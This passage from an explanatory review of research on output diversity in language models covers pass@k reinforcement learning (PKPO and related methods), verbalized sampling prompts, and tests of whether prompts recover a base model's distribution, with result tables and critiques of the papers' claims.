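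This form also handles graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. The objective is then the expected best score among k samples. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 90% of their tests, and k = 2. The best scores of the six possible pairs average 0.65, while single programs average 0.40. The 90% program raises the best score in its three pairs by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Its reward is the sum of these gains divided by the six pairs, 2.0/6, or 0.33. The 50%, 20% and 0% programs receive 0.13, 0.03 and 0 respectively.

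PKPO works for any k up to n, whereas an earlier method needed k to equal n. Averaging over many smaller groups reduces noise. PKPO also lets a developer change k during training, for example by using k = 8 to find solutions and then k = 1 to make them reliable. In one experiment, switching after 1,500 steps gave a higher pass@k than ordinary training at every k above 1, with no loss at k = 1.

### What the experiments found

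Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 16 samples per problem. They tested maths on MATH and programming on HumanEval, and used a graded reward in the programming training. They used only the easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, but it was still much harder for these models. The entropy-bonus column shows ordinary training with an added reward for a spread-out distribution, using the best of several bonus strengths. Each cell gives pass@1 then pass@16, in percent.

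| Model and test | Ordinary training | Entropy bonus | PKPO, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.9 / 44.0 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.5 / 58.2 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.9 / 65.3 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.9 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 4.0 / 8.9 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
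| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 / 8.0 | 8.0 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 43.1 |

On maths and programming, PKPO raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by about as much but raised pass@16 by much less. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while PKPO greatly improved both measures. With PKPO, the Gemma model found at least one solution to 84% of the puzzles during training, compared with 12% under ordinary training.

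Chen, Qin and colleagues report results from before and after training. Enigmata is a collection of logic puzzles, and Seed1.5-VL-Small is an internal ByteDance model tested on questions with images. Each cell lists pass@1, then pass@k.

| Model and test | Before | Pass@1 training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Enigmata | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
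| Qwen2.5-32B, Enigmata | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

The 7B model gained the most, but very unevenly across puzzle types. Its accuracy on cryptography puzzles rose from 14% after pass@k training alone to 97% after both stages, while its accuracy on sequential puzzles fell from 14% to 11%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training in the second stage. The 32B model had already reached 96% on cryptography with ordinary training, and the two-stage recipe raised its overall pass@1 by only 1.6 points.

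The two sets of results suggest that pass@k training improves even pass@1 when ordinary training is stuck on hard problems, but that it raises pass@k and slightly lowers pass@1 when ordinary training already works. Chen, Qin and colleagues' claim that the method does not harm pass@1 is therefore too broad, even for their own 32B and image models.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations for the gains. Pass@k training rewards some groups that contain wrong answers, so perhaps any reward for wrong answers would encourage exploration. But when they flipped the reward for 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers, both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, especially with more flipping and longer training. Adding an entropy bonus didn't reproduce the gains either. The strongest of three bonus settings could make the model collapse. With the two weaker settings, the model performed worse than with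 pass@k training, and its performance sometimes declined over time.

### Does it create diversity?

Pass@k training has no term for variety. Like ordinary RLVR, it rewards common and rare correct solutions equally, so a model that always solves a problem with the same memorised method gets a perfect pass@k score on that problem.

Yu (2025) makes this a general criticism in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*. For a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. The multiplier is never negative, so the objective adds no new search direction. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about Chen, Qin and colleagues' advantages, which rescale all the answers to a question together.

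With one problem and exact gradients, training on pass@1 and training on pass@k follow the same path through the model's weights at different speeds. When each reaches a success rate of 60%, the two models are identical, including their mix of methods. Pass@k training slows down as the success rate rises, and with a limited number of samples it stops once every group of samples contains a success. Any extra variety on that problem comes from stopping earlier, and some of it is wrong answers that further training would have removed.

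The diversity that Chen, Qin and colleagues measured fits this account. On maze problems, they counted the different answers among the model's *wrong* responses. Pass@k training raised this number, while ordinary training left it flat. Entropy also stayed higher with pass@k training. Both measures are useful signs that a model is still exploring, but neither shows that it knows more ways to reach a correct answer.

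If the benefit comes from reweighting and stopping early, those two changes should help without a pass@k objective. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested both, starting from W-RF, a form of RLVR that gives less weight to correct answers than to wrong ones. They also built Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k and skips those that can add almost nothing.

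| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stop after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skip problems with 6 or more of 8 correct | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

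Stopping training a quarter of the way through recovered more than three-quarters of the lost pass@256 on OlympiadBench and half of it on MinervaMath. Skipping nearly solved problems did about as well on OlympiadBench and better on MinervaMath. This is good evidence for the reweighting account, although the experiment did not include PKPO or Chen, Qin and colleagues' method.

Yu also objects that the training signal disappears where it is needed. If no sample is correct, training has nothing to reinforce, however large the multiplier. A method with a probability of 0.1% appears in eight samples less than 1% of the time, and pass@k training does nothing to make the model try it. If nearly all samples are correct, the multiplier falls to zero and training stops improving the model.

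Pass@k training gets no signal from unsolved problems, but neither does ordinary RLVR, so this limitation is no reason to prefer pass@1. The lack of signal from solved problems prevents overtraining. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that training reward kept rising when the signal from easy problems faded gradually, and levelled off when it didn't. They also combined the two objectives, giving pass@1 advantages more weight on hard problems and pass@k advantages more weight on easy ones. On logic puzzles, this beat pass@k training alone at both k = 1 and k = 8. Yu recommends keeping pass@k as a diagnostic and rewarding exploration directly. DARLING's results support this approach, since its diversity reward raised both pass@1 and pass@128 in maths.

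### Why pass@1 can fall

Pass@k training often lowers pass@1. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. The pass@1 and pass@k gradients point the same way on each problem, but they can point in different directions when training averages over many problems, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

Suppose a small update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 6% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. Average pass@1 falls by half a point, so ordinary training would avoid this update. With k = 8, the hard problem has a weight of 5.6 and the easy one less than a millionth, so pass@8 training would make the update. *POPE* (2026) describes a related competition, called ray interference, between problems a model can already solve and new ones.

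Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five separate runs. Pass@8 on new problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. During training, the cosine between the average pass@1 and pass@8 gradients fell from +0.03 to −0.25. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and negative when they conflict. They conflict only when improving on hard problems harms performance on the rest. On ARC-AGI-1, almost every problem was hard at first, so the model had little existing skill to lose.

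Pass@1 still matters to anyone who can't make several attempts. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore keeps pass@1 as the objective and changes the update so that rare correct answers lose less of their influence.

### The need for a checker

Pass@k training depends on a reliable checker more than ordinary RLVR does, because it gives the most weight to rare successes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers. On a problem the model solves 80% of the time, almost every accepted answer is correct. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

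In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when training without an answer key. The model answers each problem many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Adding Chen, Qin and colleagues' advantages only partly prevented pass@k from declining as training went on. Solution lengths also became more uniform, with a standard deviation of 400 to 650 tokens, compared with 800 to 1,500 when training used the true answers. Optimising pass@k gives more weight to problems where the model's answers disagree, and the most common answer is most often wrong on those problems.

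To fix this, they have the model check its own candidate answers when agreement is low, and they reward unusually long or short solutions when agreement is high. This raised pass@16 by an average of 18.7 points over the standard method for training without an answer key. The result suggests a model can partly replace an external checker, at least on problems with one short final answer.

Users also need a way to check outputs after training. They can run tests on 16 programs and keep one that passes, but they may have no way to tell which of 16 answers to a medical question is right. In that case, a higher pass@16 is of little use if pass@1 has fallen.

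Pass@k training is poorly suited to fixing mode collapse on open-ended requests, because it helps when good answers are rare and these requests have plenty. For example, a checker for "name a US state" would accept California every time. The success rate would be close to 100% and every group of samples would succeed, so pass@k training would not change a model that answers California 95 times out of 100.

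The graded form of PKPO can be applied more widely, since a reward model could score stories or plans. Training would then maximise the best score among k stories, even if the others were weak. The reward model's mistakes would matter more, because the highest score in a group is the one most likely to be inflated. This objective still wouldn't require the k stories to differ. If one familiar plot reliably earns the top score, repeating it k times is optimal, so a developer who wants different plots has to reward difference directly.

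## How does asking for several answers with probabilities work?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change what they ask. In a blog post, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all responding to a request for a joke about coffee with the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers in one call, each with a stated probability. A short prompt of this kind would be:

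*Write five jokes about coffee. After each one, state its probability as a number from 0 to 1.*

The method has four steps:

1. Ask for k answers, each with a probability. The team usually set k to 5.
2. Separate the answers from the numbers. The team's prompts request a structured format that a program can read.
3. Draw one answer, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
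4. Make a new call and repeat if more answers are needed.

Someone who needs many answers can keep all k answers from each call instead of drawing from them. In one variant, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. In the other, the user asks for more answers in the same conversation, so the model can see what it has already given.

In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, the five coffee jokes have stated probabilities of 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, which leaves 0.53 for jokes not on the list. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the first joke a 32% chance of being drawn and the last a 13% chance. The joke about the mugging isn't on the list, although direct prompting produced it every time in the same example. The stated probabilities therefore don't match how often the model produces each joke when asked for only one.

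The probabilities a model states can't be the literal probabilities of longer texts either. If a model gives each token of a 200-token story a probability of 0.5, the whole story has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A stated 0.12 makes more sense as a rough judgement of how typical that sort of story is.

### One favourite reply for each kind of prompt

The team's argument starts from a fully collapsed model, which always answers a given prompt with the reply that had the highest probability under the base model. Training with a strong typicality bias would produce such a model. Its reply still differs for each kind of prompt.

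Suppose there are only three possible jokes, and the base model told them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

- **Direct prompting:** the favourite reply is a single joke, so the user gets the first joke every time.
- **List prompting:** the favourite reply is a list of all three. The user picks one at random, so each joke appears a third of the time.
- **Verbalized sampling:** the favourite reply is a list with probabilities. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the user draws in proportion to them, the jokes appear as often as they did in the base model.

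In general, each answer on a list of k different items appears with probability 1/k, and an answer with a stated probability of pᵢ appears with probability pᵢ. By the proof in *Verbalized Sampling*, if every stated probability is within ε of the base model's, the final probability of each answer is also within ε of the base model's.

The argument holds only if the stated probabilities are accurate. The proof shows that a list with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution, but not that a collapsed model's most likely list would contain the right probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that models can describe distributions they can't sample from, but the probabilities they state may not match the base model's. Exact recovery also requires the list to include every possible answer, which is feasible for US states but not for jokes.

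The argument also implies that verbalized sampling has no advantage over list prompting for a user who only wants variety. In the three-joke example, list prompting spreads the answers more evenly. The probabilities help only if the user wants to recover the base model's distribution.

In the creative writing experiments, the team kept every text the model wrote and weighted them all equally, so the stated probabilities could raise the diversity score only by changing what the model wrote. The abstract for the conference version of *Verbalized Sampling* gives a looser explanation, that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to produce a single typical answer. That would explain a benefit even if the stated probabilities were wrong.

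### Poems, stories and jokes

The tests covered nine or ten models on each creative task, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 30 texts for each of 100 prompts, and the list and verbalized prompts asked for five texts per call. Diversity is semantic diversity multiplied by 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100. Each cell gives diversity, then quality.

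| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.4 / 61.9 | 22.2 / 59.3 | 30.0 / 84.0 |
| Direct, with reasoning | 12.2 / 63.4 | 23.2 / 58.7 | 39.9 / 82.2 |
| One at a time in a conversation | 14.9 / 63.0 | 26.0 / 60.3 | 57.6 / 84.2 |
| List | 18.3 / 61.2 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 / 61.0 | 34.7 / 56.5 | 62.5 / 82.8 |
| Verbalized, with reasoning | 25.8 / 64.7 | 38.2 / 57.4 | 62.9 / 83.0 |
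| Verbalized, over several turns | 23.2 / 66.4 | 36.0 / 59.0 | 62.8 / 81.7 |

Verbalized sampling roughly doubled the diversity of poems and jokes and raised that of stories by more than half. But list prompting alone produced about 66% of the gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. This is probably because a model writing the second joke on a list has the first in its context, which it doesn't in separate calls.

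The benefit of adding probabilities also varied by model. On poems, DeepSeek-R1's diversity score rose from 19.4 with a plain list to 28.0 with probabilities. GPT-4.1 scored 10.6 with or without a list, and 15.2 with probabilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, a plain list produced slightly more diversity than verbalized sampling.

Even where verbalized sampling did better, the probabilities may not fully explain the gain, because the two prompts also specified different output formats. The list prompt specified a plain list of texts, while the verbalized prompt specified a labelled record of each text and its probability. A cleaner test would keep the record format and replace the probability with something irrelevant, such as a word count.

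The team tried seven definitions of the number attached to each answer, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (lower values mean more predictable text). No definition was clearly best overall. This suggests that the number's exact meaning matters little for variety, since a model is unlikely to be equally good at estimating all seven.

The direct-prompting scores may be somewhat low because the team used a temperature of only 0.7. But when they varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems, verbalized sampling still gave a better balance of diversity and quality than direct or list prompting for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

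Asking for probabilities increased diversity more in human ratings than in embedding scores. For each task, 30 people recruited online compared pairs of texts that the same model had written with the same kind of prompt. They rated each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
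| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list again produced nearly all the improvement. For stories, it produced almost none, and ratings rose only when the prompt also asked for probabilities. This is the best evidence that verbalized sampling is more than list prompting, but the sample is small. Each average comes from 30 pairs written by one model, and only one person rated most of the pairs.

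The paper's summary reports that the method improved human evaluation scores by 25.7%. This appears to be the result for poems. The raters judged variety and did not judge quality.

### Questions with many valid answers

The evidence that list prompting causes most of the gain is stronger for short factual answers. The team used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, and collected 100 answers per question in lists of 20. Average coverage was 0.10 with direct prompting, 0.64 with a list and 0.67 with verbalized sampling, so the list accounts for about 95% of the gain. Precision fell from 1.00 with direct prompting to 0.96 with the other two methods, which means the more varied answers included a few wrong ones.

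Simulated dice rolls followed a similar pattern. Over 600 rolls per model, the average KL divergence from a fair die was 0.926 with direct prompting, 0.058 with a list and 0.027 with verbalized sampling. Asking for a list removed most of the bias, and asking for probabilities as well roughly halved what remained.

When the team asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, verbalized sampling produced 20 different states in 100 answers, with California appearing five times instead of 95. But the 100 answers came from five lists of 20. If no list contained a repeat or an invalid answer, all five must have named the same 20 states, which means the model had collapsed onto one list instead of one state, as the team's argument predicts.

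Continuing the conversation helps in that situation because the model can see its earlier lists, whereas more separate calls would not help much. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the multi-turn version averaged 0.80 coverage across the 40 questions, compared with 0.61 for separate verbalized calls and 0.60 for plain lists.

An outside test also found little benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with prompts that just ask for all the answers. The table shows coverage on the paper's set of simple questions when models could give up to 100 answers.

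| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| System prompt requesting all answers | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth. For both models, the original verbalized sampling prompt covered fewer answers than the plain request. The rest of that prompt's wording, or its place in the system prompt, therefore mattered at least as much as the probabilities. These results don't contradict the human ratings for stories, because this test used short answers, for which list prompting already works very well.

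Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows how much current models would gain.

### Simulated donations

One experiment tested how well a model can simulate real people's behaviour. It used records of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of a $2 payment to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the model being tested played the other person, using that person's profile. At each turn, the tested model listed several possible replies, and a program chose one to continue the conversation.

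The team compared the simulated donations with the real ones in 200 test conversations. One measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when they match. The other was the average difference between the simulated and real donation in the same conversation.

| Method | Gap between distributions | Difference per conversation |
|---|---|---|
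| Direct prompting | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| List prompting | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized, five replies, weighted draw | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| Verbalized, model chooses the number, equal chances | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the real conversations | 0.119 | 0.608 |

The best verbalized version halved the gap between the distributions, and asking for a list accounts for a little over half of that improvement. With DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.114, slightly smaller than the fine-tuned model's. But the difference per conversation barely changed with any prompt. Verbalized sampling made the simulated group more realistic without making the model much better at predicting what a particular person would give.

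The version that ignored the stated probabilities also did better than the version that used them. The two versions differed in the number of replies too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the probabilities weren't good enough to make a weighted draw clearly worthwhile.

The simulated person's replies became more varied, with average semantic diversity rising from 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.72 for real people. The replies were still too polished, though. Their reading level was above fifth grade, while that of real people's replies was between third and fourth grade.

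### A threshold in the prompt

A user can also ask for unusual answers, for example by requesting five responses that each have a probability below 0.10. Lowering the threshold works a little like raising the temperature, but it needs no access to the sampler, so it is useful for hosted models that ignore the temperature setting.

In tests with thresholds from 1 down to 0.001, diversity generally rose as the threshold fell, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems, stories and jokes. On questions with many valid answers, moderate thresholds worked best. GPT-4.1's coverage peaked near 0.1 and fell slightly at 0.01, but it varied by only a few percentage points overall. The team didn't test thresholds below 0.01 on these questions because the models often returned nothing.

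If a question has 20 equally likely answers, each has a probability of 0.05, so a much lower threshold may exclude every correct answer. This would explain the empty replies. Any particular story is already extremely improbable, so for stories the threshold can only work as an instruction to be less typical. The threshold is a useful control, but its value has no fixed meaning across tasks.

### Quality and model size

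Average quality hardly changed, but it fell substantially for some models. On stories, GPT-4.1-mini's quality score fell from 50.1 to 43.4 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 43.8 to 37.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 66. Llama scored 38.2 with plain list prompting, so most of its loss came from having to write a list. The team suggests that writing several answers, estimating probabilities and following the format together place a "cognitive burden" on weaker models.

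The paper also reports that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. This comes from the poem task and compares GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The per-model results in *Verbalized Sampling* make the trend look less general:

| Gain in diversity over direct prompting | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 |
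| GPT-4.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 11.2 | 36.8 |

With the standard prompt, the larger model gained more variety in only one of the six comparisons. The trend is clearer on poems when the model reasons first, because both larger models then gained more than twice as much as their smaller versions. Reasoning first raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's poem quality from 65.6 with direct prompting to 73.4, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 68.6 to 60.5. Weaker models seem more likely to lose quality, but stronger models don't always gain more variety.

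The team also tested factual accuracy on 300 short questions from SimpleQA. The answer with the highest stated probability was correct 32.9% of the time on average, compared with 31.0% for direct prompting. But Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.1%, and the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in five attempts fell from 60.3% to 49.8%. The team reports little change in refusals of harmful requests.

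### Synthetic training data

Varied answers can also make better training data. The team had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths problems with each kind of prompt, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. They then fine-tuned three smaller Qwen models on each set and tested them on three maths benchmarks. The table gives the three models' average accuracy.

| Prompt used to write the problems | GPT-4.1's problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash's problems |
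|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Direct | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| List | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Verbalized sampling | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Verbalized, over several turns | 38.2% | 36.7% |

On average, the models got worse with problems from direct prompting and better with those from verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling beat a plain list by nearly three points with GPT-4.1's problems, but by less than one with Gemini's. The results fit the idea that variety in the data helps, although the team didn't test whether the problems also differed in difficulty.

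A second experiment used deliberately wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, which can teach a model what to avoid. When asked directly for a plausible wrong solution, GPT-4.1 produced one 34% of the time and usually solved the problem correctly instead. The rate rose to 65% with list prompting and 74% with verbalized sampling. A model trained on 1,000 correct solutions reached 34.1% accuracy. Adding 1,000 wrong solutions from verbalized sampling raised this to 36.6%, while adding wrong solutions from list prompting lowered it to 33.4%.

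### How much of the base model's diversity returns?

The team's most direct test of recovery used Tulu 3, an open model family with checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The models tested were trained from the Llama-3.1-70B base model, and the task was again to write poems. The base model's diversity was 45.4. With direct prompting, diversity fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 after each of the three stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR.

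The claim that the method recovers two-thirds of the base model's diversity comes from this test, where the method scored 30 and the base model 45.4. An earlier version of the text gave figures about half as large but in nearly the same proportions: 22.5 for the base model, 5.3 for direct prompting after DPO and 15 for verbalized sampling.

After DPO, direct prompting retained 24% of the base model's diversity, a loss of 34.6 points. Verbalized sampling restored about 19 of those points, or a little over half. "Two-thirds recovered" can be misleading because it compares the final level with the base model's level, and so includes the diversity that direct prompting still had.

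Most of the diversity loss occurred during SFT, and verbalized sampling restored less than half of it. Verbalized sampling avoided nearly all of the further loss from DPO, while answers from list prompting became less diverse after DPO. We would expect this if preference training mainly strengthens a model's most likely single answers, and SFT also narrows the range of answers it can easily produce. The difference between the two prompting methods also supports a role for the probabilities, although the evidence comes from one model family on one task.

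Recovering all of a base model's variety may not be desirable, since some of it comes from errors. Poems that score 30 also may not resemble the base model's.

### Long answers, long lists and cost

Verbalized sampling costs more and takes longer when a user wants only one joke, because the model still writes five. If the user keeps all five, most of the extra expense and delay disappears, because direct prompting would also have to produce five jokes. Verbalized sampling therefore suits brainstorming and data generation better than ordinary chat, where the user sees one reply and the other four go unused.

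Asking for a longer list of answers generally increases diversity but lowers quality. The team found this with both list prompting and verbalized sampling when it tested lists of 1 to 20 candidates on poems with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It therefore used five candidates for creative writing and maths problems, and 20 only for short factual answers. Asking for more answers in the same conversation avoids one very long list, but the model has to process all the earlier turns each time.

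This method is harder to use for long answers. The experiments limited each call to 8,192 tokens, so five answers could average at most about 1,600 tokens each. The results don't show whether a model could write five good long reports in one reply.

One way around this is to ask for five short plans with probabilities, draw one, and have the model write it out in a separate call. The team similarly asked for captions about an astronaut on a horse and gave each one to an image generator. Direct prompting produced mostly photorealistic scenes, often in deserts, while verbalized sampling also produced a storybook watercolour and a baroque oil painting. However, varied plans may not lead to equally varied prose, as Lanchantin and colleagues found when they turned their keywords into full stories.

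## Do prompts recover the distribution the base model learned?

A tuned model can be as varied as its base model and still favour different answers. Suppose a base model tells three jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a prompt makes the tuned model tell them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The two distributions have the same entropy, but the total variation distance between them is 0.5. The Tulu 3 poem test, in which verbalized sampling reached two-thirds of the base model's semantic diversity, measured only how varied the poems were, not whether the base model would often have written them.

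Researchers can check whether a model's outputs match a distribution only if they know that distribution. The easiest approach is to specify it in the prompt, which tests whether the model can follow given odds. Matching the base model's distribution is harder to test, because it isn't given in the prompt and outsiders can't sample the base versions of most commercial models.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

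Jang and colleagues tested prompts that state the target probabilities. When the prompt set the odds at 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, though it gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution in a single call. When they swapped the odds, it answered B in all 200 calls, so the stated odds affected only which option won. Stating the odds also made the model more one-sided, increasing A's lead over B from 6.5 to 14.75 nats. When told to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o answered 1 every time.

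They then tried ten prompts on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and three over the numbers 1 to 5. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target.

| What the prompt asked for | Distance |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.52 |
| One answer, with a report of how skewed earlier answers were | 0.47 |
| One answer, with an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
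| One answer, with the skew attributed to "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| One answer, with a warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| One answer, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One answer, using a written sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| The probabilities, with a program making the draws | 0.03 |

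A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these targets, so most of the single-answer prompts barely improved on that. The list prompt also worked on five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose lists were never more than 0.05 from any target. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o when asked for single answers, with an average distance of 0.29, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.47.

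Writing down the probabilities is an easy test when the prompt already contains them, because the model only has to copy them. The list is harder, but its 20 items aren't random draws, since GPT-4o put them in nearly the same order every time and tended to alternate heads and tails for the fair coin. With a list of one, the distance went back to 0.30 or more on every target tested. A user who takes the first item from each list will therefore get the collapsed answer. The method works only if the user keeps the whole list or has a program pick from it at random.

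### Why temperature and sampling algorithms fail

Even if the interface allowed much higher temperatures, each target would need its own setting. The 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17. Another target had five options, the top two of which should appear 40% and 30% of the time. GPT-4o's log-probability gap between those two was more than 16 nats, so matching their target ratio would need a temperature of about 56.

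Temperature also can't change which answer ranks first. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Raising the temperature can bring that down towards 50%, but never below it. For 100 targets of other kinds, they used the correct answer to pick the best temperature for each, which removed only 19% of the error.

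The sampling algorithm in the table should work in principle. The model writes down the cumulative probabilities, picks a random number u between 0 and 1, and outputs the option whose range contains u. For a 70/30 split between A and B, it answers A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise.

The weak point is that the model generates random numbers poorly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they asked for one from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97%. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. In the 70/30 task, every u it wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65. The algorithm assigns any u below 0.7 to A, so the model followed it correctly and answered A every time. On two of the five-option targets, the model also misapplied the algorithm, and its final answer matched its own u only 38% and 20% of the time.

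### Real opinions

An opinion survey is a better test of description because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a persona with details such as age, education and party, ask one question per call, and add up the answers. Jang and colleagues did this with 100 personas and 100 Pew Research Center questions, each with a five-point answer scale, and compared GPT-4o's answers with those of real Americans.

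The persona method had an average distance of 0.46. A single call that asked for the whole population's distribution, with no personas, reduced this to 0.22. Verbalized sampling scored 0.23, which is not statistically different from the single call. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48).

Part of the problem is that each persona's answer hardly varied. For 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. Real people of the same age, sex, race, education, income and party disagree, so a persona with those six traits should sometimes give different answers.

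Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the description was closer to the survey than the personas were (a distance of 0.34 against 0.49). This doesn't fit the explanation that descriptions do well only on questions where the model has good information. But a distance of 0.22 means that 22% of respondents would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match, which is too much error for a description to replace a survey.

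### Varying the wording

Some simulations need an answer from each persona, so a single description of the population isn't enough. For these, Jang and colleagues kept the persona and the question but randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question, and the position of the persona in the prompt. They call this Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after the lead author of the persona method. It reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 (21%) with the same number of calls.

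Nearly all of the gain came from the order and the phrasing. In a smaller test, changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words produced 13% of the gain.

The simulated differences between groups also became more realistic. Across 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. This suggests that the lower distance is not just the result of noise. Almost any added spread would lower the distance for a model that keeps repeating itself, but noise would blur the differences between groups.

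Paraphrasing also helps with open questions. When Qwen3-8B had to name a city of residence 200 times, using ten paraphrases of the question raised the effective number of cities from about 1.5 to 11. This is useful when a model allows no control over sampling, but it doesn't steer the answers toward any particular distribution. In two of the 20 combinations of model and question, where the answers were already very varied, paraphrasing lowered the entropy.

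### The base model's own distribution

The US-state comparison in *Verbalized Sampling* is the most direct evidence that a prompt can recover a learned distribution. Averaged over ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the state-name frequencies in RedPajama, so the total variation distance was at most about 0.24. Direct prompting produced a distribution much further from those frequencies.

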